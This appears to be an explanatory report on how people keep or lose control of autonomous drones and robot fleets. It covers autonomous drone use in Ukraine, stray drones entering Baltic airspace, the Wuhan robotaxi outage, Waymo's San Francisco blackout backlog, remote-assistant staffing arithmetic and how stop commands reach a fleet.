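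Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told *New Scientist* that in a 2024 Ukrainian trial his drones had killed Russian soldiers with no human direction. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. He also said his company had not repeated the trial. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed.

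The argument has limits, because the National Guard's main answer to jamming has been cable, which keeps a person in control, and because onboard guidance was rare at first. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. That share is a poor guide to late 2026, when both sides use AI-powered drones, as Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

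How much control is lost also depends on how long a drone is out of contact. Being unable to recall it for the last forty seconds of an attack is a much smaller loss than being unable to recall it for several hours. The problem is therefore most worrying for long-range drones, which fly too far to be controlled by cable and may be out of contact for most of the flight.

### Drones that strayed across borders

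Long-range drones have repeatedly strayed off course. In early December 2026, Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said that Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Six fell on Estonian territory, and one of them hit a power plant chimney. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately routed drones there, and Herem saw no reason to doubt this.

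On the night before 11 November, at least four stray drones crossed into Baltic airspace while Ukraine was attacking targets in north-west Russia. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that NATO scrambled jets and officials told people to seek shelter, including in Kaunas, a city of about 300,000. Cole (2026) reports in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* that a drone of unknown origin briefly crossed into Latvia on 27 November, and that both Latvia and Estonia sent up fighters.

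None of these accounts describes an operator calling a drone back. Other people had to respond, with alerts, jets and, on 19 May, a Romanian aircraft that shot a drone down over Estonia. One possible exception is a drone that flew towards the Estonian city of Narva on 1 September and turned back to Russia before reaching the border, as Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*. An operator may have commanded the turn, but it may equally have been planned or caused by interference.

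It is less clear that jamming was to blame. Herem listed several possible causes, including human or technical errors in setting routes and the electronic or physical effects of Russian air defences. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Маємо свої плани* (2026), also mentions Russian electronic warfare only as a possibility. One of the drones on 11 November had flown over Lithuania and Latvia before it reached Estonia, and Herem had no confirmed explanation for it.

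These incidents suggest that an owner often can't bring back a long-range drone once it goes astray, but they don't show that jamming removed the means of recall. Some long-range drones, such as the basic Shahed, have no link to their crews, so they can't be recalled after launch even without jamming. Jamming may still have contributed by disrupting the drones' navigation, or designers may have decided earlier that a link wasn't worth fitting because it could be jammed.

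Herem pointed out that Ukraine had used thousands of drones against targets near Estonia over the same period. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, the 39 entries would be less than 2% of that total, and most of the entries lasted only minutes. The true number of entries may be higher, since Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

More autonomy might even have helped. Judging by Herem's list, the errors were probably in the drones' routes or navigation rather than in their choice of targets. A drone that could navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored map would be less likely to cross a border by mistake, though it would be no easier to call back.

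### Limits set before launch

People can also restrict a drone before it leaves, mainly with a time limit, a permitted area or a list of permitted targets. These limits work without a link, so jamming the command signal does not disable them. How reliable each limit is depends on what the drone has to measure to follow it.

A time limit needs only a clock, so it is the hardest to disrupt. It is tight for a small drone on a ten-minute mission but much looser over a long flight. Suppose a drone should reach its target after six hours at 150 km/h, and its planners allow 10% extra time for headwinds. The limit would let it fly for another 36 minutes, or 90 km, which is far enough to cross a border near the target.

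Restricting a drone to a permitted area depends on the drone determining its position correctly. Spoofing can defeat this limit completely, because the drone's receiver may give a position inside the boundary while the drone is over another country. The drones that reached Estonia presumably carried a planned route or destination, which did not keep them out.

A target list works only if the software can recognize what is on it. CSIS reports that the best software can pick out equipment behind decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but that it needs constant updates as the enemy adapts. A list of vehicle types is also easier to write than a rule about people. Kokhanovskyy's trial was confined to one area, and he said that everything the drones found there would be killed. Such a limit protects people outside the area but not a medic or a surrendering soldier inside it. A narrower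 rule lets a drone that has lost contact attack only what a person has already selected, which is roughly what US policy requires of some weapons.

Combining limits on area, time and target type would help, because a time limit still works if the drone's navigation is spoofed or it misidentifies a target. Together, the limits could restrict how far an unreachable drone goes and what it may attack, which addresses much of the worry about a weapon roaming freely.

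But they can't replace recall, because people set them using what they know at launch. If a ceasefire begins an hour later, or a bus full of civilians stops beside the target, the clock, the boundary and the list stay the same. An operator who could transmit only once a minute could still call off the attack, if the message got through.

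## Server failures and faults shared by a whole fleet

A jammer blocks messages between a fleet and its server, but the server can also fail by itself. If every robot needs that server, it is a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown stops the whole system. Starlink was a single point of failure for the Navy's boats because they all relied on it.

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables many robots at the same time. Losing a single point of failure has this effect, but a shared fault can also disable a fleet that has no central component. For example, 1,000 cars that don't depend on each other can all fail together if they carry copies of the same faulty program.

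### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, and each breaks down on one evening in 1,000, independently of the others. On average, one car stops per evening (1,000 × 0.001). If instead the cars never break down individually, but a server fault halts all 1,000 on one evening in 1,000, the average is still one car per evening.

The standard deviation, which measures how far a number typically strays from its average, is very different. With N independent cars that each fail with probability p, it is:

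√(N × p × (1 − p)) = √(1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 1

With one server, either every car stops or none does, so the standard deviation is:

N × √(p × (1 − p)) = 1,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

On about 37% of evenings, no car in the first fleet stops, and five or more stop on only about one evening in 270. A small recovery crew could cope with that. The second fleet would go 2.7 years on average without a breakdown, and then 1,000 cars would stop at once. A company that reported only its average number of breakdowns would make the two fleets look equally reliable.

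The table adds a fleet that divides its cars among ten servers, each of which fails independently on one evening in 1,000.

| What fails | Average cars stopped per evening | Standard deviation | Cars stopped by one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each car separately | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of ten servers | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| The only server | 1 | 32 | 1,000 |

An outside observer can use the same arithmetic to infer a common cause. If the 1,000 cars failed independently, the chance of 100 or more stopping on the same evening would be less than one in 10¹⁵⁰. Even if each car were ten times less reliable, it would be less than one in 10⁶⁰. When that many cars stop together, the stops almost certainly share a cause, even if nobody has identified it.

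### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. The police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said the outage had affected at least 100 cars.

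Tech Brew puts Apollo Go's fleet in Wuhan at over 1,000 cars, so the officer's minimum is about a tenth of it. Some of the others were presumably parked or charging. It is hard to tell whether the fault hit the whole fleet or only part of it without knowing how many cars were on the road and kept driving.

Some of the cars stopped in the fast lane of an expressway with traffic passing on both sides. The police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis.

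*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer repeated calls. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded, and a trip that usually takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Baidu compensated Lu with two free rides and two vouchers for 20 yuan (about $3) each.

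Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* describes a 26-year-old livestreamer who called customer service more than a dozen times over 30 minutes before getting through. Staff asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he contacted the police, and they got a driver to move it somewhere safe.

Other passengers got out sooner. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) ("Users find they can call Apollo Go cars in parts of Wuhan") repeats one passenger's account of waiting ten minutes, pressing the SOS button and reaching an agent within seconds. The agent offered a refund, and the passenger opened the door and walked away.

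One would expect long waits from a support desk staffed for ordinary evenings, when only a car or two breaks down. The help line may also have depended on the systems that failed. Either way, passengers lost the use of their car and most of their access to help at the same time.

### What caused it

In a preliminary assessment, the police attributed the outage to a "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. This could mean a failed server, a broken network connection or a fault in the cars' own software.

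Some reports of a network fault came from Baidu itself, through the automated message that Lu heard and the agent who answered the passenger's SOS call. Neither is a formal finding, and the agent may have known little more than the passenger. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that communication between the cars and the company's servers had probably broken down. Zhu thought a failure of the driving software was less likely because so many cars had stopped at once.

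TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites analysts who suspected either a problem with cloud communication or a weakness in the system's algorithms. Either could have triggered a "safe stop", an automatic halt in response to a fault. Some later Chinese reports are more definite. The news site ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) ("Baidu's Apollo Go reportedly back in service in Wuhan") calls the event a cloud system failure but gives no source for that diagnosis.

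A lost link is the most likely explanation, but there is little evidence for it. As Zhu argues, the cars failing at the same time shows that they shared a cause, but that cause could also have been a bad update or a faulty map. Some SOS calls got through, so at least some cars could still communicate, although the SOS line may use a separate connection. A reachable server that sent bad data could also have had the same effect on the road.

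On 2 April, a Wuhan transport official said the authorities would publish their findings. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg story from 24 July, reports that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. FintecDaily found on 5 September that Baidu had still not explained the cause or said what it had fixed. Without these details, other companies can't check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

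### China's response

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. Two weeks later, after a meeting of the ministries for industry, public security and transport, the government ordered local authorities to inspect their road-test programmes and correct any problems. *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (Wang and Woo, 2026) mentions no specific technical remedy in that order.

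The government also stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves under set conditions without a person ready to take over. According to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), companies could not expand their fleets or start new test projects. The freeze also covered Baidu's competitors. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that Baidu's shares fell 3.9% and its rivals' shares fell less.

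Officials finished the industry-wide review in late June, and some cities gradually began issuing permits again. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Residents of Wuhan had posted videos of Apollo Go cars on the streets since early July, some with safety drivers inside, and by 3 August customers could order rides in three districts, mostly suburban areas with simpler traffic. In one district, the app accepted orders but users waited a long time without getting a car.

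On 18 August, Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its app. The notice lists network faults, communication failures, hacking and power cuts as known risks, which passengers accept by ordering a ride. The notice may protect Baidu in a dispute.

China now requires an onboard fallback. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that the industry ministry already included this requirement in draft rules issued on 12 February, almost seven weeks before the Wuhan outage. Under the draft, a Level 3 car, which may ask its driver to take over, must be able to pull out of the way and stop if the driver doesn't respond.

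The final standard, GB 44721-2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving. The authorities approved it on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027 (CCTV News, 2026). It is China's first legally enforceable standard for these systems and replaces a voluntary one from 2024, according to *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026). When something goes wrong, a Level 4 car must aim to move itself to a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic, and stop there, according to Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线* ("Automated driving gets a safety baseline", 2026).

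An ifeng column, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) ("A hundred days since Apollo Go broke down in Wuhan"), describes a clause even closer to the Wuhan case, in the version of the standard that officials completed on 16 June. If communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the clause requires the car to respond reasonably using its own systems and forbids it from leaving the problem to remote staff. TechNode confirms that the published standard covers remote assistance. It is unclear whether officials added the clause because of the Wuhan outage, but the timing would fit, since they completed this version two and a half months later.

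### Why onboard driving does not remove shared faults

Apollo Go's cars were Level 4 vehicles and did not need remote drivers. If the network explanation is right, they could probably still drive when they lost contact, but their software stopped them because of the loss. Although the driving was done onboard, the cars still needed the server's permission to operate.

A car that needed no server could still share faults with the rest of its fleet. In December 2023, for example, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo found that the software on both cars had wrongly predicted how the towed truck would move. In February 2024, the company announced its first recall, which covered the old software on 444 cars.

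The other 442 cars had the same fault but did not crash that day, because they didn't meet that truck. A shared fault causes a mass failure only if something triggers it in many robots at once. When the trigger is a rare scene on one street, the crashes are spread over time, much like independent breakdowns. An update, a new map or a particular date can affect every car within minutes. So can an outside event, such as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when many Waymo cars sent requests for remote confirmation at the same time.

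Onboard autonomy therefore removes the loss of the server as a trigger but leaves the other triggers in place. Maps are still a risk because a company usually sends the same map to every car. According to FintecDaily, Apollo Go suspended service in August 2024 because of a map fault. The report gives no details, so it is weak evidence about how many cars the fault affected or how.

Robots that use the same AI model can also share its faults. They may all misread the same unusual object, whether the model runs onboard or in the cloud. A cloud model adds the risk of an outage, which could affect several companies at once if they all use a service like Physical Intelligence's.

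A shared fault can also disable the stop command across a whole fleet. Suppose an update breaks the software that handles the command. The cars can drive normally for months until someone tries to halt the fleet and none of them responds. People saw the needless stop in Wuhan immediately, but this kind of fault can go unnoticed until the command is needed. A company can find it earlier by regularly sending real stop commands to a few cars.

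### Groups that lose members or a leader

A leaderless group should cope well with losses because no member is essential. In August 2026, some swarm researchers estimated that a decentralised swarm stays effective after losing up to 30% of its members, whereas losing 5% can make a centrally run swarm fail its mission. They took the figures from separate earlier publications and did not test the two designs against each other.

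The 30% figure rests partly on a simulation of 50 robots that divided tasks among themselves. At step 400, the experimenters disabled 30% of the robots, and the rest continued to coordinate well. In another study, simulated groups that had learned to work together lost 10, 30 or 50% of their members. Groups with well-designed algorithms kept working even after large losses. But the experimenters chose the 30% setting in the first simulation, so that result doesn't show whether a swarm would fail at 35% or still work at 60%.

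The 5% figure has weaker support. It relies on a trade press article and on the argument that preprogrammed drones don't reorganise when some drop out. In a light show, the others fly on and leave gaps in the picture. Kiva's centrally planned robots kept working when one broke down, so this is not a general property of central control. The claim that decentralised swarms tolerate six times the losses is therefore not a measured result.

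A better argument against central control is that if one computer makes all the decisions and has no replacement, losing it stops the whole group, even if every robot still works. In a hierarchical group, losing a squad leader disrupts only that squad, which then needs a new leader. Swarms that automatically pass control to another robot, like those UNIDIR describes, can survive the loss of a leader.

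Some evidence for leaderless groups also comes from physical robots. Harvard's Kilobots, which are about 3 cm across, exchange infrared messages with their neighbours. A swarm of 1,024 assembled itself into shapes using simple local rules, and individual breakdowns did not spoil the shape as long as enough robots remained. However, the robots moved slowly across a flat surface, which is much easier than driving in traffic.

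These experiments remove some robots and leave the others healthy, so they are relevant to the first fleet in the calculation, where breakdowns are independent. A software fault that all the robots share could disable the whole swarm. A group that survives a 30% loss may have no protection against such a fault, since every robot runs the same program.

### Backup servers

eWeek's *Baidu Robotaxi Failure Strands Riders in Wuhan* calls for robust failover, which means switching automatically to a backup when the main system fails. If two servers each fail on one evening in 1,000, independently, both fail on the same evening only once in a million, or about once in 2,700 years.

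Real servers are rarely that independent. They may share a power supply, a network provider, a software version or an administrator who makes the same mistake on both. If one in ten failures has a cause that affects both servers, they fail together on about 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 of evenings, or once in 27 years. The backup is still very worthwhile, but joint failures are about a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the servers were independent.

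A backup server works best when the main server has clearly stopped. If the main server is running but sends out a bad map, the backup may hold a copy of the same map. If the link between the cars and the data centre fails, a second server behind the same link can't help. Wang cites analysts who recommended reviewing the redundancy of onboard systems, servers and communication links together.

Dividing the fleet among servers limits the damage from each failure. With ten servers, as in the table, part of the fleet stops on about one evening in 100, which is ten times as often as with one server. But the company then has to recover 100 cars instead of 1,000. That is probably a good trade if the recovery crew can handle 100 cars, but it only works if the servers don't all receive the same faulty update.

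### Staged updates

A company can install an update on a few cars first and extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. In a fleet of 1,000 cars with a first group of 50, an update that stops cars within minutes would stop 50 of them instead of all 1,000.

Staging is less effective against rare faults. Suppose the update makes one car in 1,000 stop on a given day. Testing it on 50 cars for a week gives 350 car-days, and the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − 0.999³⁵⁰, or about 30%. Once the whole fleet has the update, the fault will stop a car about once a day. A fault that appears only on a certain date, or only when the server is unreachable, can pass every stage unless engineers test those conditions.

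Sending out an update slowly is also risky when the update fixes something dangerous. Waymo began sending out its fix for the towed-truck fault on 20 December 2023 and finished on 12 January 2024, so for about three weeks some cars were still driving with a fault the company knew about.

### Varied software

If half the cars ran a different program, a fault in one program would leave half the fleet working. But two driving systems cost far more to write than one, and each would get only half as much road experience.

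The two programs may also share more faults than their designers expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had programmers separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than if their faults had been independent. People tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Two driving models that learned from the same recordings could likewise share a weakness.

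Engineers can apply the idea more cheaply by varying only the part that handles emergencies. A car could carry a small, separate program, written by a different team, whose only job is to bring the car to a safe place when the main system or the server fails. This program would be much easier to test than a complete driving system, and the company could leave it unchanged when updating everything else. It would still depend on the car's brakes and power supply, and probably on some of the same cameras.

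## How many robots one person can oversee

A driverless car that is unsure what to do can ask a remote assistant, but an assistant can solve only one difficult problem at a time. The assistants' attention therefore limits human help as much as radio coverage does. If 500 cars ask for help in the same minute, most will have to wait, even if every radio link works.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers in human-robot interaction use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate effectively. It depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

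Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot demands:

Attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

If each robot demands a tenth of a person's time, that person can operate ten. Fan-out is therefore one divided by the attention demand:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

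If each robot needs one minute of help after every nine minutes alone, the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. The added 1 is the robot the person is helping while the other nine work. Someone who drives a car remotely can hardly look away, so the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is about one.

Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time but may reduce the amount of work done. They also noted that interaction time tends to rise with the number of robots, because the person has more situations to remember.

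Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first left a robot alone and timed how long it kept making progress, but these times were much longer than users actually left robots alone. Users redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead, and they set short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, and divided that by interaction time. They split interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot to help, recalling its situation, solving the problem and giving the command. The first two probably take longer as the group grows, so a fan-out measured with a few robots may be too high for a larger group.

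The original formula also assumes that a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time it spends waiting:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the robot in the example waits two minutes for help each time, the fan-out falls from 10 to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4. The robot may wait because the person is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed that it needs help.

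In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated attack drones, with one of four levels of help from the computer. Failing to notice a problem caused 63% of the waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67%. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In another version, the computer suggested changes to the schedule, and people became so absorbed in perfecting it that they lost track of the drones.

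Only three people used each version, so these percentages are rough, but they are a good reason to treat the basic formula as an upper limit. Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing a group of robots and also found signs that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

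### When every car asks at once

Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road, and each needs 30 seconds of help once an hour. One person can handle 120 such requests an hour, so the company needs 800/120, or about 7 people. If a shared event, such as a storm, raises this to ten requests per car per hour, the company needs about 67 people.

| | Ordinary hour | Shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car | 1 | 10 |
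| Neglect time | 59.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Fan-out | 120 | 12 |
| Total requests | 800 | 8,000 |
| People needed if always busy | 7 | 67 |
| People needed if busy 70% of the time | 10 | 96 |

If the company has 20 people on duty, they are busy only a third of the time in an ordinary hour, so a manager might think there are too many. In the first hour of the event, they can answer 2,400 of the 8,000 requests, which leaves 5,600 waiting.

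That figure assumes cars keep sending requests while they wait. If each car instead stops until it gets an answer, it has only one request open at a time, so the queue can't be longer than the fleet. Twenty people answer 40 cars a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer every 20 minutes. It drives for 5.5 of those minutes, receives help for half a minute and waits for 14. At any moment, about 220 cars are driving and 580 are stopped. Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave 360 cars stopped.

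The fan-out formula treats robots as independent, but a shared event makes them need help at the same time. If a company uses its neglect time from an ordinary day, the formula will not predict this.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and can usually cross without help. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

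According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The requests created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) later filed a timeline with the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They met dark signals from about noon and, in Waymo's account, had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It ordered the fleet to pull over and park so that it could bring the cars back to its depots in waves. It resumed most of the service the next day.

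In those 11 hours, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, an average of almost two stops per car. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the backlog. But the total also doesn't show how long the longest stops lasted.

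The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Another Waymo car held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. City records also suggest problems beyond the backlog. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car near the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests. Most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

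The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. That is only about one call every ten minutes, which a small dedicated team could probably have answered. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the surge in requests from its cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The same staff were therefore probably handling both the calls and the cars' requests.

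Since 1 July, California has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds, according to the Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A quick answer helps a dispatcher only if the person who picks up can get the car moved. According to the overview, companies must also report when several of their cars become immobilised together.

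### Why the cars got stuck

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts first suspected the blackout had cut the mobile network between the cars and their remote assistants. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered this too in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a Stanford commentary that he labelled as speculation. He also suggested that the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or that Waymo might have sorted and assigned requests poorly once there were too many. Bad sorting can make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. For instance, some cars were blocking others, so assistants needed to free the one in front first, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

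Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they started having problems. By Waymo's timeline, that would have been almost an hour before it did.

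Waymo's account supports Koopman's diagnosis because it describes assistants who were still answering, but too slowly. It doesn't show whether Waymo managed the queue badly or had too few people, and it doesn't rule out some network trouble as well.

In San Francisco, as in Wuhan, cars that drove themselves still depended on a central service. The weak point in San Francisco was human attention, while in Wuhan it was probably a server or network.

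### The software change

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars there to expect dead traffic lights. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the city hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights.

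One person can send a single instruction to the whole fleet instead of giving thousands of cars the same answer individually, and this takes no more work for 8,000 cars than for 800. However, the instruction still has to reach the cars, and it helps only with an event that engineers have prepared for. After an earthquake, cars might meet rubble, crowds and damaged bridges as well as dark traffic signals, and a single instruction could not deal with all of them.

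Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports two proposals for such cases. Koopman and Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the paper on the drone experiment, want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants regulators to make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. San Francisco has asked California to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet.

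### Remote staff per car

The best available figures are from Waymo, which had about 70 assistants for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds, one assistant can handle 120 an hour, which is enough for about 2.8 requests per car per hour. The real limit could be higher because some cars are always parked or charging, or lower because not every assistant is trained for every kind of request.

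At the same ratio, the 829 cars in the blackout area would have had about 19 assistants, close to the 20 in the example. But Waymo assigns requests from a shared pool, so assistants who normally help cars in Phoenix could also help in San Francisco. All 70 assistants together could answer 8,400 thirty-second requests an hour, which would cover the 8,000 in the example but leave very little time for the other cities. Sharing staff works well when one city has an emergency, but much less well when two cities have emergencies on the same day.

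Other companies have published less. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Without that number, a staffing ratio means little, because one person could easily handle 43 cars at one request an hour but couldn't keep up at ten. Waymo also told Markey that its ratio was confidential, although anyone can calculate the average from the two totals it published.

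The number of robots one person can oversee also depends on the type of help they need. Tesla told Senator Markey in a letter that its staff can, as a last resort, drive a stuck car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Somebody doing this can't help any other car, so a few such cases could take up much of a small team's time.

Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule, according to the website Human Progress. Under the old ratio, 800 cars would have 267 operators, four times as many as the example needs during its shared event. That many operators would protect very well against surges, but employing them would use up much of the money saved by not having drivers.

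Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. This seems a sensible rule for every fleet, although it works best when demand rises gradually. If hundreds of cars already on the road all need help within minutes, refusing new bookings doesn't free any of them.

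### Fewer requests and fewer human checks

The easiest way to increase the number of cars one person can oversee is to have the cars request help less often, but this also gives people fewer chances to notice errors. A car that misjudges a situation with high confidence doesn't request help, so no assistant sees the error, and hiring more assistants wouldn't change that.

Suppose a car would misjudge one dark junction in 1,000, and an assistant would catch nine out of ten of these mistakes. Checking all 7,000 crossings would then prevent about six errors, but at 30 seconds each it would take 58 hours of work, most of it in one afternoon and evening. Preventing six crashes would easily justify 58 hours of pay, but it might not justify hundreds of cars blocking junctions while ambulances try to get past.

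The checks can also introduce errors. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car acted on bad advice even though the companies say their cars ignore it. Such mistakes are probably more likely when assistants are rushing through a long queue.

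Waymo was probably right to drop most of the requests about dark traffic lights. Dark lights are common, the rule for them is simple, and the cars had already crossed thousands of such junctions. Human checks are more valuable in rare situations, where the car has less experience and requests are less likely to arrive in bulk, unless a disaster makes the rare situation common. People can also use Waymo's new alert to look for patterns across the fleet. Fifty cars hesitating at junctions in the same district are a much clearer sign of a problem than one car hesitating.

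The harm a queue does also depends on what each car does while it waits. Smith argues that a car counts as Level 4 only if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits for remote help. If it pauses in a lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith would arguably class it as Level 3. If the cars in San Francisco had parked at the kerb after a minute without an answer, they would still have delayed passengers but would have blocked far fewer junctions.

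## Stopping a fleet by command and by loss of signal

A car that is waiting for a remote assistant has usually stopped already. Remotely stopping a robot that is moving and hasn't asked for help is harder. Someone can send it a stop command, or it can stop by itself when regular messages no longer arrive. The command works only while the link does, so most fleets also need the automatic stop.

### The path of a stop command

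Suppose there is a fire in a warehouse and the shift manager wants all 500 robots to stop. The command goes through these steps:

1. The manager presses a button, or calls someone who has access to the fleet server.
2. The server checks that this person has the authority to stop the fleet and works out which robots the order covers.
3. The server sends the command over the network, ideally ahead of video and other traffic.
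4. Each robot receives the message and checks that it is genuine and recent.
5. The robot gives the command priority over its current task and begins to stop.
6. The robot reports that it has received the command, and reports again once it is standing still.
7. The server shows the manager which robots have not reported.

People can cause much more delay than the electronics. Over a good link, steps 2 to 4 take less than a second, but a phone call in step 1 can take far longer, as emergency dispatchers found in the San Francisco blackout.

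The robot needs to report twice, once when it receives the stop command and again when it has stopped, because a robot with worn brakes or a software fault could receive the command and keep moving.

A robot that doesn't confirm a stop command may have missed it, or it may have stopped and sent a confirmation that got lost. Suppose a message gets through with probability 0.99 in each direction. Of 500 robots, about 5 miss the command, and about 5 of the other 495 send a confirmation that never arrives. The manager sees about 10 silent robots and can't tell which of them are still moving.

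More messages reduce the server's doubt about whether a robot received the stop command but can't remove it, because the last message might always be the one that got lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. The server should assume that a silent robot is still moving and resend the command. This is safe only if a repeated command has no further effect. If the same message switched a robot between "stop" and "go", a second copy would start it again.

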